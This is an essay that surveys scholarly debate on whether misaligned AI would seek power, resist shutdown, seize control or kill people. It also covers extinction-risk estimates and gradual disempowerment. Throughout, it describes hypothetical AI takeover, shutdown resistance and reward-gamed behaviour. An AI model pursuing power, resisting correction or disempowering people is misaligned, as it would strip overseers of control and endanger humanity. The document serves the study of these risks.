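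Misalignment alone doesn't establish that a system would seek power over people, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the system treats some form of human disempowerment as much less bad than it is. In rapid swamping, the system values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowerment.

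To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a well-designed system would score the disempowerment of humanity at minus one billion. A system with catastrophic underweighting might score it at minus ten, so a modest gain elsewhere would outweigh it. A system prone to rapid swamping might correctly score it at minus one billion but also count each paperclip as one point, so if it could make a trillion paperclips, they would outweigh the loss.

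Thorstad accepts that training produces misaligned goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he argues that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to test treatments faster if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The scenario is a well-known example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

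He has three further objections to the theorem. The first is that it is mainly about shutdown. A system already trying to disempower humanity would have a reason to resist being turned off, but this doesn't explain why it would try in the first place. The objection is weaker as a reply to worries about AI rule than to worries about extinction, because people would already have lost much of their control over a system that could reliably prevent its own shutdown. Even so, the theorem shows only that most reward functions favour staying on, not how much harm an agent would do to people to stay on.

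Second, the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the left door in the earlier example stands for shutdown, and a developer replaces the one room behind it with five rooms in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways. The best of the eight rooms is now behind the left door five times in eight. Thorstad calls his own version of this trick Dreamland. If adding rooms changes what the agent does, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it doesn't, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting rooms are alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do. A defender of the theorem could answer that the futures open to a running agent differ in ways that matter. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without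 such an assumption.

Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more rearrangements in which he is a criminal, but doesn't make him more likely to become one. Likewise, whether an AI system could easily have ended up with dangerous values depends on how it learns, which the theorem does not model.

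None of this shows that AI systems won't seek power. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments haven't established that AI systems would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways, and that their defenders need to say more about how AI systems work and what they would want.

### Tarsney's version, and the case of near-total power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad, among others. He thinks the idea behind the existing theorems is partly right and tries to isolate that part, though he agrees that the theorems make fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and the situations they face.

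In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and always makes the choices with the highest expected utility. Tarsney treats the utilities as random to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals. Every outcome is equally likely to receive a given utility, every range of possible utilities has a nonzero probability, and the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

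Power in this model is the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the various outcomes. One position clearly offers more power than another if the agent could do everything it could do in the other position, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can either act or do nothing, while a dead agent can only do nothing.

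Most real options open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will take the first option to rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest will take the second, because its chance of success is then 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown.

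The prediction becomes stronger as power approaches its maximum. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position could be better for it, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind Tarsney models, unless they already had very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near total control and pursuing power is very risky, instrumental convergence might predict relatively little.

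Tarsney's analysis gives some support to Vitalik Buterin's view that advanced AI should be spread among many parties. If that analysis is right, rivals with their own AI would make a takeover attempt less attractive, as well as less likely to succeed.

Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power must take it away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group would accept anyone's choice of toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't give way must compete for power at least partly, but he has not worked out when disempowering others would be useful for most goals. He also sets aside agents that dislike seeking power in itself.

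### A reply on Carlsmith's behalf

Carlsmith's report predates Thorstad's paper but contains much of an answer to it. He notes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are too poor, while most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances. They have roughly the same abilities as everyone around them, they face laws and social pressure, and gaining power usually takes years of effort. A system far more capable than people might escape most of these limits, leaving only its own values to hold it back.

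Thorstad says his values would keep him from robbing a bank even if he could get away with it. So the two sides agree that values could be enough, but they disagree about whether training will reliably give AI systems values that hold up when near-total power is within reach.

The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence on that question. Carlsmith expected capable systems to understand what people want, since they need that understanding to be useful. He sees the difficulty as getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A system could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a fraudster may know the law better than his victims do and still break it. The exchange does count against an older worry that a machine would carry out its instructions literally because it couldn't understand what people meant.

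Thorstad also asks Carlsmith to show more than his argument requires. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, but the power-seeking premise concerns only some of the systems in use. Disempowerment could also result from the combined actions of many systems, even if none of them aimed at it. One badly misaligned system among thousands might be enough if it could get far ahead of the others.

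If this reply is right, instrumental convergence is no longer enough to support the argument by itself. Carlsmith's defenders would also have to estimate how often training goes badly wrong and explain why the well-behaved systems would not stop the others. Evidence on this is hard to get because Tarsney's analysis is most predictive for a system with a real chance of near-total power, and developers can't safely give a system that chance to see what it does. Experiments on current models can only test smaller or simulated versions of the same choice.

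### The argument in public debate

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' reasoning about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

An argument much like Carlsmith's appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. In this argument, AI systems become vastly more capable, have goals that do not match human welfare, and develop subgoals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Most possible goals have no place for humans, the speakers reasoned, so a capable enough system overrides or displaces humanity, causing extinction or catastrophic harm. Hostile machines that rise up against their makers, as in *The Terminator*, appeared in only four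 chains. Five optimists replied, in six chains, that AI systems lack the drives that evolution gave people. Four other optimists argued that a truly intelligent system would weigh several goals instead of pursuing one above all else, which resembles Thorstad's point about bank robbery.

Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about existential risk to their sources and found that about 40% were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about what is good or bad. These figures describe the guests of one podcast, not the public or AI researchers as a whole. The language models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection.

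The podcast version goes further than the published arguments in two ways. It includes extinction as a possible result, whereas Carlsmith's premises end with people losing power, which they might survive. It also treats the number of possible goals that leave no place for humans as evidence of what a real system would want, and Thorstad rejects that step. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually aim for good rewards, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything close to random goals.

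Their proofs show only that an agent will tend to choose the option with more power if it reliably maximises reward or expected utility, if nobody knows anything about its goals, and if that option gives it everything the other does and more. Developers do know something about the goals of the systems they train, though perhaps not enough. The proofs also give no probability that any actual AI system will seek power over people.

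## Would an AI system that had taken power kill people?

Whether people would die after misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power is a separate question from how likely such a takeover is. Writers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree widely on this question. Some expect the AI to kill everyone, while others think a large part of humanity might survive but have no power.

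### Death as a side effect

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them in the course of gathering resources. An AI with almost any large-scale goal can do more with more energy, and it could burn living things for energy. The Sun offers far more, and an AI could collect it by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched the planet.

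Soares argues that an AI would take Earth's energy even if it also mined asteroids, as long as collecting that energy used up less than it yielded. He is replying to the common objection that the AI would mine asteroids instead, because Earth holds so little of the solar system's energy. The AI would also have a reason to start soon, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, and it could get to some that it would otherwise lose.

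Soares's other reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence, which is also a risk in the Sable story. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt.

Part of the reason people haven't killed all the cows, Soares says, is that nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt the same way about people would keep them alive. But Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

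He acknowledges that the argument doesn't by itself show that people would probably die. It describes what would happen if the AI were completely indifferent, but doesn't establish that the AI would be.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on the post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it by killing people, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that built as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product, which Christiano considers a more likely cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Keeping Earth liveable might delay the AI by about a month, which is almost nothing if it will go on to use the resources of many galaxies.

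If sparing people took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even slight concern for them could be enough to save them. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and they make small sacrifices for gods they don't believe in and for characters in stories. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and that nobody can confidently rule out some concern for the civilisation that built it.

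He still puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. If several AI systems were at war, a few days' delay could decide the winner, so none of them could risk slowing down to spare people. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to be sure of keeping power. An AI might also have a goal that people's survival would prevent, such as turning Earth into a data centre.

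Christiano agrees with Soares that people could threaten a weak AI, but not a very powerful one. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep people from causing it serious trouble using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. If they are right, the danger from Soares's second reason is greatest during the takeover and soon after.

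Soares replied that he doesn't expect long wars between AI systems, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He doubted this would help, because the AI might satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of humanity and let the real people die. He compared this to people who decide to preserve nature but redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

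### Whether slight concern would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In it, he replies to people who think the size of the solar system would protect humanity.

Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of the light that leaves the Sun. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune and gets about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect that he would want to.

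Yudkowsky's fraction falls within Christiano's range, so they roughly agree on how much of its resources an AI would have to give up to keep people alive, but they disagree about whether it would be willing to. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a whole solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive today would need around 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He doesn't expect people to get this sunlight through trade, because their work wouldn't necessarily be worth more to the AI than the light they used.

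The essay assumes that at least one AI would try to collect all the sunlight it could. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods and lived quietly off one solar panel, the company would regard that AI as a failure and build another. He also says that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. These arguments give some reason to expect ambitious systems, but an ambitious system could still care a little about other things.

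A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give them even a small share of the resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be an entire galaxy, and the AI might prefer to keep it.

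Whether the AI would kill people depends on how it values additional resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can have a billion galaxies but must give up one to spare humanity, and that it values humanity's survival at 0.01 points. If every galaxy is worth one point, sparing people lowers its score by 1 and raises it by only 0.01, so the AI lets them die. Now suppose that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before, so that the AI's score from galaxies is the natural logarithm of the number it has. Giving up one galaxy in a billion then lowers its score by about a billionth of a point. The 0.01 it gains is about ten million times as much, so the AI spares people even though it values their survival no more than before.

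Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns of this kind. By slight concern he meant that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, and he would call the commenter's example a slight preference. He finds slight concern fairly natural, because even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought this insensitivity to very large numbers was a human trait that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Human behaviour is the main evidence for Greenblatt's view, and it is hard to know how far it applies to a mind formed differently, through training.

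Slight concern for people might also be too little to save them from an impatient AI. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything the AI hoped to achieve by about 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt agrees that impatience could doom people, but points out that it would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from a plan that took years to produce results, and would have more reason to accept a deal from people in the meantime.

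### How Greenblatt estimates the death toll

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction and an expected death toll of about 50% of the people then alive. He calls the subject "very speculative" and his notes "pretty low-effort", but he explains how he reached the numbers, so readers can see which ones matter most.

He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human being within 300 years. His definition of death includes changing people against their will so drastically that they become, in effect, someone else, but not copying people's minds onto computers with their consent.

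In his estimate, industrial expansion is the largest source of deaths. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people, or they might expect some other power, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the systems were impatient, were competing with each other or never got round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

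Greenblatt sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI systems would care about people much more than slightly, which cuts the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. The systems might also have no interest in rapid expansion. Allowing for both possibilities, he gives expansion a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. Counting the cases where fewer people die, he expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

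The takeover itself could also kill people. Killing large numbers of people might make it easier for AI systems to seize or hold power, and failed attempts along the way could be deadly too. Greenblatt thinks the deaths at this stage could range from almost none to most of humanity. The toll would probably be higher if the systems were weaker, since they would have more to fear from people, but some systems might want to keep human allies for a while.

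He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people. It could come to want this because people feature so heavily in its training that it ends up with strange preferences about them.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it causes extinction | Greenblatt's estimate of the wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, if expansion does not cause extinction |
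| An active wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction come to roughly 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings the total to around 50%. This total averages over outcomes ranging from extinction to the survival of nearly everyone, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die.

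The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least a slight motive. Someone closer to Soares's view might put that chance at 10%. With Greenblatt's other numbers unchanged, the chance that the AI had a slight motive and that it was enough would fall from about 70% to 8%, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. The calculation can't settle the argument between Soares and Christiano because its most important input is a guess about which of them is right.

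Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for what people should do now. Survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of their future, which he thinks would probably be much worse as a result. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain when it isn't would mislead them about what they care about most.

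### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Even an AI that wanted to kill everyone might find it difficult. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could do it, without considering whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread to be wiped out.

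*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, examines nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concludes that human extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. According to the report, some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. It considers engineered pandemics and deliberate, extreme heating of the planet possible extinction threats, but concludes that either would be immensely challenging to carry out.

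Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity might not cause extinction. It would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that an attempt to create such a disease would be more likely to fail than to work.

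According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of doing so
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

An AI that had already taken over would have much of what is on this list. It would control the important physical systems and have little need to hide. A commenter makes a similar point under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study. Past genocides show that whoever controls a population can destroy it even with simple technology, and an AI that could not be removed would have all the time it needed. RAND's findings are therefore more reassuring about an AI that attacks a world still under human control than about one that already rules.

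Vermeer also says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That doesn't contradict Soares, because the team didn't examine a machine economy that spreads across the Earth or blocks out the Sun. Soares argues that the AI wouldn't need extinction as a goal, because people would die as a side effect of it building something else.

### Five routes to extinction

AI could also be involved in human extinction without any AI system meaning to kill people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all human beings. They classify possible cases by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. These categories cover every case, and a case that fits more than one goes in whichever comes first in that order.

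In one story of unintended omnicide, robots win legal rights and take over almost all work. People become a minority of consumers and then of voters. Solar panels bring in more money than crops, so they come to cover the farmland, and most people eventually die of hunger or other effects of the machine economy. As this happens, many people accept it as an unavoidable side effect of progress.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a scenario in which states are responsible because rival governments give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. Each attack sets off a larger one, and the leaders can't stop the escalation without looking weak. In a scenario where institutions are responsible, robotics companies are at war with governments. One company releases a disease, hoping to bargain for its safety, but the bargain fails. An individual or a small group might also use AI assistants to kill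 as many people as possible.

In the stories about states, companies and individuals, the AI systems could be following someone's orders. Making them obedient would not prevent these deaths and might make some of them easier to cause.

The classification also puts two parts of Soares's argument in different categories. An indifferent AI that froze the Earth by surrounding the Sun would cause unintended omnicide, because it would not intend to kill anyone. An AI that killed people to stop them from building a rival would fall under intent by AI, as would Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, which releases biological weapons to clear people out of its way.

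Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities that people can prevent, and don't say how likely each one is. Intent by AI is one of five routes, but it may account for more or less than a fifth of the risk. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing.

### What the estimates of extinction risk measure

The chance that AI would kill everyone became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could do so by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he also said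 Anthropic was "trying its best". The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts carried out the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to its main question on the subject was also 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

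That agreement is misleading, because the survey question combined extinction with disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording from the 2023 round, which set no deadline and asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A world in which everyone lived comfortably under an AI ruler that nobody could remove might count as a yes, although nobody would have died.

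| Source | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% | Extinction, assuming that AI has taken over | 300 years after the takeover |

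The same beliefs can produce very different answers to these questions. Suppose someone thinks a permanent AI takeover is 20% likely at some point and accepts Greenblatt's numbers for what happens next. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, this person should answer 20% to the AI Impacts question, 5% to a question about extinction alone, and less than 5% to a question about extinction within ten years.

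By the same arithmetic, if all of the risk in Hubinger's estimate came from takeovers and a takeover had a 25% chance of causing extinction, his estimate would imply a more than 40% chance of a takeover early enough to kill everyone within the decade. We can't tell from his single number whether he thinks a takeover is that likely, thinks it would be deadlier than Greenblatt supposes, or is counting other routes to extinction.

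The time frames are also easy to mix up. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, but the Los Angeles Times, in its summary of the article, applies Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", which would shorten the period to about four years.

Public figures often give their estimates as "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, but they define doom differently. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and co-author, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Axios lists figures of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer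 Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess, but he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts invited people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and about 10% of them replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in those places. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a nearly identical question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The authors attribute the gap partly to who had chosen to attend, and partly to different wording and two years of progress between the surveys.

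Researchers' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions. Answers about human extinction, which has no precedent, could be just as sensitive to wording.

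A low figure can likewise result from the question asked. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can believe that extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection when she told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and that she doesn't think predictions of extinction are. Hubinger's forecast has a deadline, but if people are still alive in 2036, that will hardly count against it, because anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance also gives survival a 90% chance. Hinton himself has described such numbers as a "gut feeling". They are evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't establish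 whether an AI that had taken power would spare anyone.

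## Do governments protect people only because they need them?

An AI system that followed every instruction could still leave people worse off, if it took over the work that had made them worth looking after. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this into an argument about whole societies. They say that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people, and that AI could end this dependence. Their case has three main premises:

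1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI systems could replace people in each of these roles, and competition will push firms and governments to let them.
3. Voting, consumer choice and other deliberate forms of control would not make up for the loss.

If all three are true, institutions face less pressure to serve people, and in the worst case people can no longer secure food or safety.

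The first premise concerns the influence people have because governments need them. For example, a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to build schools even if no minister cares about children. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit pressure may matter more than elections, and that people find it hard to see because they have never lived without it. They don't claim that it has made governments kind. States that needed their people have still seized property and committed genocide. But such states eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and AI could remove that limit.

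### Why no hostile AI is necessary

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that this argument does not require AI systems to be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude. Competition pushes AI companies to automate the human steps in their research, and it would push other firms to automate too. Their owners would get what they asked for, but people would make fewer decisions. The process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and Mowshowitz thinks it might take just a few years.

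In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. One person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humanity. He also expects cheap copies of leading models to keep ownership widely spread and to leave plenty of checks and balances.

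Cowen's point about collusion doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who don't describe a conspiracy. Robbing someone may take coordination, but a man can lose his income through neglect alone, if a thousand firms each find that they have no use for his work. Cowen's question about control also supports his opponents' case. If people did well without being in charge because incentives happened to favour them, they should worry more about a change in incentives.

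Wide ownership is a better reply. Mowshowitz answers that owners would have to let their AI systems act alone or lose to people who did. Owners might then give up their say in how a business runs, but shareholders today rarely run their companies and still receive dividends.

### The economy

For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most production is therefore work that people do for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a customer's coffee because they want to earn money, and she pays for it with money she has earned. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might also do the work people would have moved to.

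Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, and it works without rest, a minimum wage or social security contributions. People may also stop training for a profession once they expect AI to take it over, which makes them easier to replace.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or state payments, but less and less of the economy responds to what they want. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making necessities for customers who can't pay. People might then be unable to afford food even if entertainment were almost free.

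Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but says the income will go to whoever owns the machines, who by default will be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could copy them, and the resulting competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything above that and give the money to people. AI advisers could also manage the investments of people who know nothing about finance.

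Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people without wages would depend on the state more. Another commenter said that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in several leading AI companies at the time. Davidson thought such barriers would concentrate wealth among the people who could invest, rather than among AI systems.

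His reply therefore offers more reassurance about humanity as a whole than about most individuals. He expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital.

### The state

Modern governments raise much of their money by taxing people, which gives them a reason to keep those people productive. If machines produced most of the wealth, that reason would weaken. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but doubts that taxation matters so much. He thinks people's influence comes more from their ability to strike, rebel or stop turning up for work.

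Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. A regime that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it grew.

Elections could continue throughout this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend, write and explain laws. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would rely on the same systems. A government that needed neither the voters' taxes nor their cooperation would also lose less by taking away their rights.

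Davidson agrees that a state in this position would have less reason to serve its citizens, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose power as well. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies are few enough to make a deal. If AI systems are aligned, truthful advisers could also warn them in time.

Kulveit answered that someone can hold formal power but have little real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. In the same way, government AI systems might serve the institution rather than its nominal head. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power so peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers, and later kings gave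 way because they had seen what happened to earlier ones.

### Culture, and how one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors for followers. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but a belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems could pass ideas to one another, so an ideology hostile to people might survive without human believers.

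A harmless early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

Davidson found the general point persuasive but thought that people would still decide which culture succeeds, because they would have the money. He argued that people harmed by addictive content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. Kulveit replied that culture also determines what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence Elon Musk's thinking, though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have very little money. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive and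 that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture.

If companies no longer paid people, the state might be able to make up for it by taxing the companies and giving everyone an income. But the state would then depend less on people's taxes, and people would depend more on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would leave people in more danger if the state stopped serving them. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and then use the new laws to become even richer.

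Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI and requiring them to invest it and live on the returns. The state would have less leverage over people because their income would not depend on a new government decision every year. But a government that no longer feared its citizens could still seize the investments.

Davidson also asks why the economy, the state and culture would not correct one another, since they serve people fairly well now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each can influence the others for the worse as easily as for the better, and that all three would face incentives to replace people with AI. A state that was supposed to correct the economy would itself be under pressure to replace people. Davidson complains that their paper is too abstract to show how strong these incentives would be, and he would like to see specific cases, such as an incentive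 to stop producing food.

### Whether anyone would keep power

Davidson accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if people solved the technical problem of alignment. But he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that gradual change would give people time to see the problem and respond. Mowshowitz worries that some early steps, such as making very capable AI available to everyone, could not be undone.

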